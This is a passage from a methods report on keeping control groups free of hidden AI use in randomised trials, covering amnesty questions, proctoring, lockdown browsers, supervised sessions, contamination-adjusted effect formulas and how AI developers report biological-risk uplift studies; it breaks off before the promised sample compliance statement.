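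The threat of losing payment may deter some people from using AI, but it gives the rest a reason to lie about it. The 720-worker experiment gives mixed evidence on whether warnings also lead people to lie. On the ordinary page, the direct request, which mentioned monitoring, lowered admissions much more than it lowered the detector's estimate of AI use. With copy and paste disabled, however, workers who got the request admitted more AI use than those who got none (9.1% against 4.9%), although the detector found less AI use among them. These groups were small, so chance may explain part of either result. Researchers who rely on reports should still separate them from any punishment, because that removes one reason to lie.

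An amnesty lets people admit AI use without penalty. After the 720 workers had finished, the researchers promised to pay them whatever they answered, even if the instructions had mentioned monitoring, and said their Prolific accounts wouldn't suffer. Most of the workers with strong signs of AI use still denied it. Some may not have believed a promise that came so soon after a warning. Every worker was offered the amnesty, so we don't know how many would have confessed without it.

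The timing of an amnesty involves a trade-off. If students know from the start that they can admit anything without consequences, some may take this as permission. In the essay trial, the rule already promises full payment to students who report accidental use, and the page could extend the promise to deliberate use once the essay is in:

> Thank you, we have your essay. Your answers here can't change your payment or any bonus, and we won't report anyone to the platform. To understand our results, we need to know which tools people used, even if the rules didn't allow them. While working on the essay, did you:
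>
> - read an AI summary in search results?
> - ask a chatbot for facts or ideas?
> - use AI to correct, reword or translate your own text?
> - use AI to write any part of the essay?
> - do none of these?

Asking participants about specific actions helps because a student who had AI reword a paragraph may not think of that as "using AI". Specific questions also separate incidental exposure from deliberate use. Researchers have to keep their own promise to participants, including paying the bonus, or regular participants will learn not to believe the next one.

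They could then ask students who chose the last answer to confirm it on their honour. Jacquemet and colleagues did something similar with the workers who hadn't sworn an oath before flipping the coin. Workers could refuse without penalty, and those who had claimed many heads, or finished too fast to have flipped at all, were less likely to swear afterwards that their answer was true. A refusal would be a reason to look at the log, but not to exclude a student, since some people dislike oaths.

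## Can supervision and locked-down devices keep AI out?

Researchers can also make AI harder to reach by watching participants while they work or by controlling the devices they use. These measures can keep AI use very low during an hour-long session in a supervised room. In a study that lasts for weeks, they work only while participants are in the room, because most people have a second device at home that the researchers can't see.

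The table lists the main methods, from least to most strict. Researchers often combine them. A determined participant can get round any of them, so they reduce AI use without ruling it out.

| Method | What it blocks or shows | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested screen recording | Shows AI use on the recorded screen | Other devices, and everyone who declines | Reviewing time, private messages on screen |
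| Remote proctoring | Shows the participant and usually the screen | Anything outside the camera's view | Fees, filming people at home, false alarms |
| Lockdown browser | Blocks other programs and websites on that computer | Other devices | Installation problems, no ordinary web searches |
| Study-owned devices on a filtered network | Blocks known AI websites and features | Personal devices, AI tools missing from the block list | Equipment, technical staff, travel |
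| Supervised room | Lets staff see and stop forbidden use | Brief use that staff overlook, anything outside the session | Staff, rooms, a smaller and more local sample, an artificial setting |

### Asking for a screen recording

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to check their control group, but recordings are much less useful when participants can decline to send them. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (Stadler, Katins and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people on Prolific to describe how someone would use a piece of software. Some had a writing assistant provided by the researchers, but nobody was allowed to use outside AI. The researchers offered $5 for a screen recording, on top of about $7 for a half-hour session, but only 11 people sent one.

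Anyone who had used a chatbot was unlikely to volunteer a recording that showed it, so the researchers couldn't use those 11 recordings to judge the other 49. They had also recruited only people with at least 1,000 previous submissions and an approval rate of 99% or more, and warned that they would reject and report anyone who used outside AI. They still had to reject and replace eight submissions because of low quality or outside AI.

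Compulsory recording prevents missing evidence, but some people will refuse to take part. As with a pledge not to use AI, researchers should ask for agreement before random assignment. Somebody also has to watch the recordings, which would take about 133 hours at normal speed if the essay trial's 200 control students each wrote for 40 minutes.

### Remote proctoring and lockdown browsers

Remote proctoring uses a webcam, and usually a view of the screen, to supervise people at home. A person watches live, or software flags behaviour, such as looking away, for someone to review later. Most of the evidence comes from examinations, because universities and professional bodies adopted remote proctoring widely during the Covid pandemic.

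In a controlled test for *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues had 30 computer-science students take an exam while Proctorio, a commercial program, monitored them. They told six students to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly. The software flagged none of the six cheaters, and an independent human reviewer caught one. With only six cheaters, the software's detection rate could be as high as about 40%, and computer-science students may be unusually good at avoiding detection. Most of the students nevertheless believed that proctoring would deter cheating. If participants in a trial believe the same, proctoring may reduce AI use even if it catches few people.

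Automated proctoring also wrongly flags honest people, some groups more often than others. *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) found that such software was more likely to flag students with darker skin, especially women. Face detection has often worked less well on darker skin, which could explain the difference.

Human review of flagged sessions should prevent some false accusations, but institutions may not do it. The proctoring company ProctorU stopped selling fully automated monitoring in 2021 and said that institutions had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged.

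A lockdown browser fills the screen and stops people from opening other programs or websites. It can block a chatbot in another tab and many of the AI features built into ordinary software, though researchers need to test it on the operating systems that participants use. It can't stop participants from using a chatbot on a phone. The browser can also interfere with screen readers and dictation software, and some people won't install it on their own computers.

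Lockdown browsers suit closed-book tasks best. In the essay trial, students may search the web, and a browser that allowed this would also let them reach AI. The researchers could permit only a fixed list of websites, but then the control group would have fewer sources than people normally do.

### Why examination bodies have returned to test centres

Some organisations with long experience of remote proctoring have largely given it up. In December 2025, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which examines accountancy students around the world, announced that it would end remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards against them.

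The Law School Admission Council runs the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools. It announced a return to test centres from August 2026, with exceptions for medical needs and serious hardship, and gave test security as the reason. It had already decided in 2025 to suspend online testing in mainland China because of concern about organised cheating.

If organisations that can spend heavily on security no longer trust remote supervision, researchers shouldn't treat a webcam as proof that a control group worked without AI. Remote proctoring may still be useful in research, though. A professional exam can shape a career, so candidates have far more reason to cheat than someone earning a few dollars for an essay. Examination bodies also worry about stolen questions and impostors, which matter less in most trials.

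### Eight weeks on study-owned devices

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how far researchers can take supervision and device restrictions in a long study. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone.

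Participants worked on laptops and phones that belonged to the study. Filters on both the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including AI Overviews, which the Web tab or a browser extension can also hide. The control group had the following access:

| Access | Examples |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, research databases, online courses and textbooks |
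| Read-only | Reddit, question-and-answer sites, social media |
| Blocked | Chatbots, AI Overviews, email, messaging apps, chatrooms |

The read-only rule let participants learn from old forum discussions but not ask for help. Together with the block on messaging, it stopped control participants from getting answers from an expert or someone in the treatment group during a session. The treatment group had the same restrictions on contact with other people, so the restrictions didn't favour either group. They made the trial less realistic, though, since a beginner working alone could normally post a question on a forum.

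A block list covers only the tools researchers have thought of, and AI can appear inside websites they want to allow. For example, Hong and colleagues classed Reddit's Reddit Answers as an AI tool and blocked it even for the treatment group, so that everyone in that group would have the same models.

The two groups also worked in separate spaces. Monitoring software recorded which programs and websites participants used and for how long. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, trained safety officers oversaw participants continuously. The officers were there mainly to prevent accidents, but they probably also made it harder to use a personal phone unnoticed.

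None of these safeguards applied once participants went home. The rules barred everyone from studying the tasks outside sessions and barred the control group from getting help from AI, but the researchers could not observe whether participants obeyed. A control participant who got stuck one day could have asked a chatbot that evening and returned with the answer, and the trial's software would have recorded nothing unusual.

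Control participants also knew how to use AI and had a growing reason to want it. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, which gave the groups a similar starting point but also taught future control participants how to get good answers from a chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the treatment group, which had it, became less convinced.

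In the exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the control group said they had never used an AI tool during the study. Two said they had used one once, and two said occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who reported AI use changed none of the trial's conclusions. However, exit surveys miss some AI use, and if all seven who didn't answer had also used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%.

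Secret AI use is unlikely to explain why the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome. The main obstacle to finding one was that so few people succeeded. Only four of the 77 people in the treatment group and five of the 76 in the control group completed all three core tasks. Even if all five successful control participants had secretly used AI and would otherwise have failed, leaving four successes against none, the researchers' own statistical test would give a p-value of about 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

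Contamination could matter more for the individual tasks. On one of them, 53 of the 77 treated participants succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 controls (p = 0.059). If just one of those 42 had succeeded only because of secret AI use, the corrected p-value would be about 0.04. The estimated benefit would barely change, but some readers would treat the result differently because the p-value would be below 0.05.

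This degree of control is expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, so together they spent about 22,600 hours in the lab. They earned hourly pay, plus a bonus for completing the trial. At Massachusetts's minimum wage of $15, their time would cost about $340,000, before staff, equipment or space. Participants also had to live near the lab and be free for four hours every weekday, and 81% were undergraduates. Twenty-five people (12 controls and 13 treated participants) dropped out or missed too many sessions to count as having completed the trial.

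### One hour in a supervised room

A short session leaves participants much less time to use AI out of sight. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States to test whether AI helps students learn. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write a roughly 500-word essay. They then took a short test without outside help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

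The researchers did the following to keep the control group free of AI during the first session:

1. They ran two computer labs at the same time, one for each group. In the experiment's pre-analysis plan, which has the same title, Contractor and Reyes (2025) specified labs in separate buildings.
2. A member of staff told students to put their phones away. From the second time slot onwards, staff also read out the rule on AI, which had previously appeared only on the screen.
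3. Dividers between desks stopped students from seeing one another's screens.
4. Two proctors in each lab watched the students and recorded any forbidden use on a seating chart.
5. The survey page saved the essays periodically, so that the researchers could look for large blocks of text that appeared suddenly.
6. At the end of the second session, a survey asked students which tools they had used in the first.

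Control students' computers opened with Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Treated students had a ChatGPT account already logged in, and its records showed that about 68% used it. In the control group, one or two of the 104 students (1% to 2%) used ChatGPT, depending on the measure. With a group this small, the true rate among similar students could be as high as about 7%.

The treatment group's records also provide a check on self-reports. About 62% of treated students said they had used AI, although it was allowed and 68% had used the account. Some may have forgotten during the intervening week. Control students had more reason to deny using AI, so their reports may miss a larger share of use.

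An AI-text detector, however, classified 12.8% of the control group's text from the first session as AI-written. Contractor and Reyes suggest this reflects a mixture of real AI use, false positives and students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. But the detector flagged only 4% of the group's text from the second session, when nobody had access to outside sources. False positives and natural style should have affected both sessions, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

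The other nine percentage points equal about nine complete essays. Some of that text may have come from chatbot use that the proctors missed. Students could also have copied from an AI Overview or an AI-written website, since the control group had Google open and the measures relied on instructions and observation. The two essays had different questions and time limits, so comparing them can't establish where the text came from. Any AI help in the control group probably made the measured benefit too small. Access to AI raised scores on the first test by 0.27 standard deviations, and a similar advantage remained a week later.

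Proctors can miss rule-breaking even during a test. All students had to take the first session's test without outside help. Proctors caught three of the 102 control students for whom the researchers had complete data, and two others later admitted using AI without permission. In the treatment group, proctors caught about 9% of students and about 11% admitted unauthorized AI use, but fewer than 2% were both caught and admitted it. Proctors caught about one in six of the treated students who later confessed. The two measures cover slightly different offences, but the small overlap suggests that each missed some students.

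Treated students were more likely to cheat on the test, perhaps because they had just been using ChatGPT in an open tab. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain on that test. Closing the tab automatically, or switching to a lockdown browser for the test, would have removed much of the temptation.

Supervising people for an hour is affordable for many researchers. The first session took 32 hours of proctors' time, with two proctors in each of two labs for eight time slots. Students received $50 for attending both sessions, and the researchers drew 30 prizes of $100, with more chances for students who performed better. The payments and prizes came to about $13,000, or a little over $60 per student, excluding staff. Of the 256 people who signed up, 45 never came to the first session.

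The greater drawback is that supervised sessions are less realistic. Students had little else to do in the lab, and both groups spent about the same time learning. In ordinary coursework, many people use AI to finish sooner and may then study less. Researchers can use a supervised session to measure what students learn from an hour with AI, but not whether they would study that long outside the lab.

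Researchers who can't supervise everyone could supervise a random part of the control group. In the essay trial, 50 of the 200 control students might write in a supervised room while the others work at home. Higher scores at home would suggest hidden AI use, though other sources of help can have the same effect. Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments*, found that people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher when unsupervised. The difference was larger on tests whose answers were easy to find online.

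With 50 students supervised and 150 at home, the estimated difference in scores would have a margin of error of about 0.32 standard deviations. The comparison could therefore reveal widespread cheating but not cheating by a handful of students. Nerves or better concentration in the supervised room could also affect the scores.

### What separating the groups can prevent

Putting the groups in different rooms stops control participants from seeing a treated participant's screen or overhearing a chatbot's answer. It also makes proctoring easier, because any chatbot in the control room is against the rules. But rooms can differ in noise, equipment or the strictness of their proctors. Contractor and Reyes dealt with this by randomly choosing which lab would allow AI in each time slot.

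Keeping the groups separate is harder when people work or study together for months. One option is to assign whole classes to treatment or control, so that classmates have the same access. *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2026) compared this with assigning students individually. The trial took place in a chemistry course at Georgia State University, where a chatbot texted reminders, quizzes and study advice to students in the treatment group.

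In spring 2024, the researchers assigned students individually in one large lecture and by whole laboratory sections of about 25 students in another. Any control student who asked for the chatbot could have it, but nobody asked in either lecture. Nobody asked the following autumn either, when the researchers assigned students individually in three more lectures. The two semesters included 433 control students.

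This result is less encouraging for a no-AI control group than it looks. Lecturers didn't mention the chatbot, and only 10% of control students who answered a survey knew it existed. But every control student in the essay trial has probably heard of ChatGPT and can open it without asking anyone. Mata and colleagues also counted only requests for the course chatbot, so their figures would not include control students' use of other AI tools.

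The researchers did find signs of spillover. Of the treated students who answered the survey, 30% had shared the chatbot's messages or information from them with classmates, but only one control student reported receiving any. Some of the information may have gone to other treated students, and control students may not have known that a friend's advice came from the chatbot. If treated students shared equally with both groups, about 15% of the control group might have received something.

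Assigning whole sections would reduce this spillover, but at a high price in precision. Students in the same section have the same teacher and timetable, so their results tend to be alike, and 25 of them provide less information than 25 unconnected students. The usual correction divides the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of students in each section, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between sections. The researchers assumed a ρ of 0.10. With 25 students per section, the divisor is 3.4, so a planned trial with 1,600 students would be roughly as informative as one with 470 unconnected students.

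Mata and colleagues express the same cost as the smallest effect that a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting. It is 0.13 standard deviations with individual assignment and 0.25 with assignment by section. If a share c of the control group receives the full benefit of the treatment, the figure for individual assignment rises to:

**smallest detectable effect = 0.13 / (1 − c)**

This gives 0.14 at 10% contamination and 0.19 at 30%, and it reaches 0.25 only when contamination (c) is 48%. Below that level, individual assignment is more precise even with the contamination. But the required sample grows with the square of 1/(1 − c), so restoring the original precision at 30% contamination would take about 3,265 students instead of 1,600.

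The 48% figure assumes that assigning whole sections removes contamination completely. That may be nearly true of a chatbot that only the university can provide, but it isn't true of ChatGPT. If 20% of control students used their own chatbots under either scheme, assigning sections instead of individuals would raise the smallest detectable effect from 0.16 to 0.31. The study would lose a great deal of precision without preventing any of that use.

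In a short study, researchers can avoid the trade-off by assigning people individually and then sending the groups to different rooms, as Contractor and Reyes did. This prevents spillover during the session with almost no loss of precision. Separate rooms can't stop students from talking afterwards, and about 6% of the Middlebury students reported sharing information between the two sessions. In a study with several sessions, researchers can ask participants not to discuss the task until everyone has finished, and give them a new question each time so they have less to pass on.

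## How should a study be analysed and reported when some controls used AI?

Few researchers can be sure that nobody in their control group used AI. The safest approach is to analyse all participants in their assigned groups, whatever they did afterwards, and to report how many people in each group used AI. Readers can then estimate how much AI use among controls shrank the measured effect.

### How contamination dilutes an effect

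The intention-to-treat estimate is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned. Suppose that in the essay trial, 90% of the treatment group use the chatbot and 10% of the control group secretly use one too. Some students would use AI in either group, some would never use it, and the rest, known as compliers, use it only if they are in the treatment group. Researchers see each student in only one group, so they can't tell which students are compliers, but random assignment gives both groups roughly the same mix.

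| Students | Share of each group | Treatment average | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use AI in either group | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| Compliers | 80% | 68 | 62 |
| Would never use AI | 10% | 64 | 64 |
| Everyone | 100% | 67.4 | 62.6 |

Students who would use AI in either group score 66 in both, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Nor do those who would never use it. The whole difference of 4.8 points comes from the compliers, who make up 80% of each group and gain six points each. Therefore:

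**intention-to-treat estimate = complier effect × (u₁ − u₀)**

Here u₁ is the share of the treatment group that uses AI and u₀ is the share of the control group that does. Subtracting one from the other leaves the share of compliers. Researchers can observe everything except the complier effect, so they rearrange the formula:

**complier effect = intention-to-treat estimate / (u₁ − u₀)**

In the essay trial, dividing 4.8 by 0.8 gives the six points. Economists call this figure the local average treatment effect and usually estimate it with a method called instrumental variables.

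Cruces and colleagues report the figures needed to apply the formula to the Argentine trial. Among less educated participants, 81% of the treatment group and an estimated 11% of the control group used AI, and access to the assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations. Dividing this by 0.70, the difference in usage rates, gives a complier effect of about 1.77. If the usage rates are exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 2.02. For better-educated participants, the same calculation gives 0.834 / 0.71, or about 1.17.

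Contamination explains less than half of the gap between 1.24 and 1.77. If AI helped everyone equally and no less educated control had used it, the intention-to-treat estimate would have been 0.81 × 1.77, or about 1.44. The rest of the gap comes from treated participants who didn't use the assistant.

Cruces and colleagues mention the complier calculation in a footnote but base their conclusions on the intention-to-treat estimates, because they wanted to measure the effect of access to AI. They call these estimates conservative compared with what they would have found if the control group had used no AI. Their main finding, that less educated people gain more, holds under either analysis, because the difference in AI use between the treatment and control groups was almost the same at both levels of education.

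### Where AI studies strain the assumptions

The formula works only if the two groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures at the start but dropout can undo. In the Argentine trial, only 1,174 of the 1,795 people assigned to a group finished. Completion rates were similar (64% in the treatment group and 66% in the control group), as were the backgrounds of those who finished. If many controls had quit because they disliked working without AI, the remaining ones might have been unusually capable or patient.

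Assignment must also affect scores only by changing whether people use AI. A control student who resents missing out on the chatbot may put in less effort and score lower, and the formula would count that lower score as a benefit of AI. Spillover also breaks this condition, because it raises control students' scores without their using AI.

A more common problem is that control participants use a different AI from the one in the trial. The formula requires people who would use AI in either group to score the same in both. Suppose those students score 70 in the control group instead of 66 because their own chatbot is better than the one the researchers supply. The difference between the groups falls to 4.4 points, and the formula gives a complier effect of 5.5 points instead of 6. If they score 63 because they use AI only briefly for fear of being caught, the formula gives 6.4.

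If AI helps everyone equally but the controls' own AI provides r times the benefit of the supplied one, the correct formula is:

effect of the supplied AI = intention-to-treat estimate / (u₁ − r × u₀)

The Argentine trial's assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers had preloaded it with the report that participants needed to analyse. The effect for less educated participants would be 1.65 standard deviations if the controls' own chatbots were half as helpful as this assistant, and 1.93 if they were 50% more helpful.

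The final condition is that nobody does the opposite of what their group requires, using AI only when assigned to work without it. Someone who doesn't want researchers reading their conversations might do this, avoiding the trial's assistant if treated but using a private chatbot if assigned to the control group. Treated participants may also use a private chatbot instead of the assistant, and many studies don't check for this. Cruces and colleagues looked for outside AI use only in the control group, although 19% of treated participants also left the page. If 5% of the less educated treated participants used only outside AI, the true usage rate would be 86% and the complier effect would fall to 1.66. Researchers should therefore run the same checks on both groups.

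### How many more participants a contaminated trial needs

Contamination and non-use in the treatment group both increase the number of participants a trial needs. A single rule covers both, according to J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials:

**required sample = sample needed with full compliance / (u₁ − u₀)²**

If half the treatment group and none of the control group use AI, the trial needs four times as many people. (One sentence in the guide leaves out the square, but its worked example includes it.)

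In the Argentine trial as a whole, 84% of the treatment group and 13% of the control group used AI, a difference of 71 percentage points. The trial therefore needed about twice as many participants as it would have with full compliance (1/0.71²). Contamination alone multiplied the required sample by 1.4, or (0.84/0.71)², and non-use in the treatment group had about the same effect. If no one in the control group had used AI, the trial would have had the same power with about 840 participants as it had with 1,174.

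The formula gives a result close to the simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, where about 9% undetected cheating increased the required sample by up to 30%. With 9% contamination and full use in the treatment group, the formula gives a 21% larger sample, but it leaves out the extra variability that secret AI use adds to control scores. If AI raises scores by 1.5 standard deviations, 9% contamination increases the variance of control scores by 18%, which raises the average variance across the two groups by 9%. Including this extra variance makes the required sample about 32% larger (1.21 × 1.09 ≈ 1.32).

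The square rule also assumes that people who gain more from AI are no more likely to use it. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie examines what happens when this assumption is false, using an example in which nobody in the control group gets the treatment. When take-up in the treatment group falls from 100% to 50%, the chance of detecting the effect drops from 99.7% to 64.7%, but only to 90.4% if the people who take it up are exactly those who gain most.

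Contamination shrinks the measured effect more when the controls who use the chatbot are the students who gain most from it. Suppose everyone in the treatment group uses the chatbot and gains six points on average, but the 10% of students who would use it even if assigned to the control group gain 12. The measured effect is then 4.8 points, and the trial needs 56% more students than it would without contamination. If those students gained only the average six points, the figures would be 5.4 points and 23%. The complier effect is only 5.3 points, because the students who gain most are not compliers. McKenzie calls the square rule, which gives the 23% figure, the conservative choice for planning a trial, but it may underestimate the sample needed when controls are contaminated.

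### Why deleting suspected AI users can make the error worse

Removing control participants who seem to have used AI could bias the results, because people who cheat probably aren't a random subset of the group.

Suppose the essay trial has 100 control students. Without AI, half would score 70 and half would score 54, for an average of 62. The chatbot adds six points to anyone's score, and everyone in the treatment group uses it, so that group averages 68. Ten control students secretly use AI, and the researchers identify exactly those ten.

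| Who the ten secret users are | Estimate if the researchers keep them | Estimate if they delete them | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weaker students | 5.4 points | 5.1 points | 6 points |
| Five weaker and five stronger | 5.4 points | 6.0 points | 6 points |
| All stronger students | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 6 points |

If all ten are weaker students, deleting them leaves 50 stronger students and 40 weaker ones. These 90 average 62.9, which is higher than the whole group would have scored without AI. The estimate is then further from the truth than if the researchers had done nothing. Deleting ten stronger students instead would make the chatbot look more useful than it is.

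The treatment group contains similar students, but the researchers can't remove them to restore the balance. Everyone in that group is allowed to use the chatbot, so the researchers can't tell who would have cheated as a control. Real checks also flag some honest people and miss some AI users, which can skew the remaining control group further.

Checking measured characteristics can't rule out this bias. In the Argentine trial, deleting the suspected AI users would change the control group's mix of education levels only slightly, and that change would shift its average score by less than 0.01 standard deviations. But those users may also have differed in motivation or ability, which could matter much more.

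Researchers can safely exclude people for something they did before random assignment, such as failing a check on the sign-up page. They can also remove duplicate accounts from both groups, as long as assignment doesn't affect who has one. If they want to show results without suspected AI users, they should present this as a secondary analysis and state the exclusion rule in advance.

### Giving a range instead of one number

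Researchers who have identified the AI users can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. Suppose the 90 control students who did not use AI average 62 and the treatment group averages 68. The average that the other ten control students would have scored without AI is unknown. If it could be anything from 0 to 100, the whole control group would have averaged between 55.8 and 65.8 without AI, and the chatbot's effect is between 2.2 and 12.2 points.

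That range is too wide to be very useful, but reasonable assumptions narrow it. The ten AI users averaged 68. If AI didn't lower their average, they would have averaged at most 68 without it, so the effect is at least 5.4 points. If they would have averaged at least 50 without AI, the effect is at most 7.2 points. Readers who doubt either assumption can substitute their own.

Often researchers have only a rough idea of how many controls used AI. They can then show how the complier effect changes across plausible rates. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends sensitivity analyses that take contamination into account. This is what one might look like for less educated participants in the Argentine trial:

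| Control group's AI use | Complier effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Sample needed, compared with no contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.53 | 1.32–1.75 | 1.0 times |
| 5% | 1.63 | 1.41–1.86 | 1.1 times |
| 11% (the researchers' estimate) | 1.77 | 1.53–2.02 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 2.04 | 1.75–2.32 | 1.8 times |
| 35% | 2.70 | 2.33–3.07 | 3.1 times |

AI has a large benefit in every row, so the contamination rate affects the estimated size of the benefit but not the conclusion that AI helps. The range of rates should reflect where the study took place. No calculation can give a reliable estimate when nearly as many controls as treated participants use AI. At 80% contamination, close to what Xu and Malkin found on MTurk, the formula would divide the Argentine result by 0.01 and produce an absurd effect of 124 standard deviations.

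### When the contamination rate is wrong

The accuracy of the corrected effect depends on the accuracy of the estimates of AI use. If a check flags controls who did not use AI, the estimated contamination rate is too high, so the formula divides by too small a number and the corrected effect is too large. The corrected effect is too small if the check misses controls who used AI.

In the earlier example, an AI-text detector flags 9.8% of the control essays, which implies that about 10% of the control students used AI. The intention-to-treat estimate of 4.8 points then gives a complier effect of six points. The table shows how the results change if the detector's error rates differ from what the researchers think.

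| Detection rate | False positive rate | Estimated AI use among controls | Complier effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 6.0 points |
| 80% | 4.5% | 7% | 5.8 points |
| 40% | 2% | 21% | 6.9 points |

The detection rate matters more here and is harder to measure. Suppose the Argentine trial's word-count rule missed a quarter of the less educated AI users in the control group, as it would have in the treatment group. Then nearly 15% of the less educated controls used AI, and the complier effect was about 1.9 standard deviations.

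These errors matter most when the groups' AI use is similar. If 90% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group use AI, underestimating the control group's rate by five percentage points makes the corrected effect about 6% too small. If half the control group uses AI, the same mistake makes it about 11% too small.

An interval that treats the estimated contamination rate as exact is too narrow. Researchers can instead repeat the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the intention-to-treat estimate, the detection rate and the false positive rate at random from their plausible ranges. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in all three.

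### Why a null result needs a contamination rate

Dividing the estimated effect by the difference in AI use between the groups scales the estimate and its confidence interval by the same factor. This can't make a statistically insignificant result significant, but it changes the upper limit on the effects that the trial can't rule out, which is the most important figure in a safety test.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the control group to 7 points in favour of the treatment group. The table shows how the 7-point upper limit changes with contamination, assuming everyone in the treatment group used AI.

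| Control group's AI use | Largest benefit consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 points |
| 5% (four people, as reported) | 7 points |
| 14% (also counting the seven who didn't answer) | 8 points |
| 50% | 14 points |

Suppose a developer had decided to strengthen its safeguards unless it could rule out a benefit of ten points. At the reported contamination rate, it could keep its safeguards as they are. If half the control group had used AI, the developer would have to strengthen them, even with the same scores. Readers need to know the contamination rate to tell which decision the result supports.

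Even with no contamination, the trial can't rule out a benefit that would more than double the control group's success rate. Active Site reports that the results as a whole suggest a positive trend, although it wasn't statistically significant.

The contamination rate matters less when a result is clearly positive, unless someone uses that result to set an upper limit on the benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls on biology problems (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A developer citing this result to argue that the benefit is at most sevenfold would need to show how few controls had used AI.

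### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological risk. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies in developing it. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks, which are sets of test questions given to the model itself. Uplift studies appear only in an appendix of provisional guidance, based on interviews with people who had run them.

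The appendix recommends monitoring for contamination and spillover, for example by giving participants devices with monitoring software. Evaluators should generally report what they did to limit non-compliance and contamination. The guidance adds that it "may also be helpful" to document notable cases and discuss how they may have affected the results.

This is a sensible start, but it doesn't include a contamination rate among the things to report. The scored criteria also leave out uplift studies, so a developer could earn full marks without mentioning its control group. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard's first version doesn't cover everything an uplift study may need to report.

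Uplift studies would also benefit from one of the benchmark criteria, which is that developers report what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this in advance. A developer running an uplift trial could state beforehand the contamination rate above which it would not treat a null result as reassuring.

### What AI developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial on biological risk. The trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days, and the control group had "only basic internet resources". McCaslin and colleagues quote a more specific description from Anthropic, "2023 level online resources", but point out that the internet has changed since 2023.

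In a control group of ten, one secret AI user means 10% contamination. A trial with ten people per group can reliably detect only effects above about 1.3 standard deviations, and one secret user would raise that limit to nearly 1.5. For a trial this small, the developer should describe each suspected case as well as giving a percentage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes no group working without AI in its human-run tests of biological and chemical risk. Experts instead rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (crucial insights that few experts could provide). Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

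In a separate exercise, biologists and specialists in using language models worked together to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but nobody tried to do it without one. Such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, confidence in AI's help grew only among participants who didn't have AI.

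Anthropic applies safeguards as if the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons. That decision doesn't depend on a null result, so the lack of a control group matters less for it than for the company's conclusion that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. That conclusion rests partly on expert ratings, with no direct comparison between people who had the model and people who didn't.

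Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable if an earlier trial supports the assessment, but readers then need to know how that trial kept its control group free of AI.

### A short compliance statement

A few sentences are enough to report the essential information. For an essay trial with 200 students in each group, the statement might look like this:

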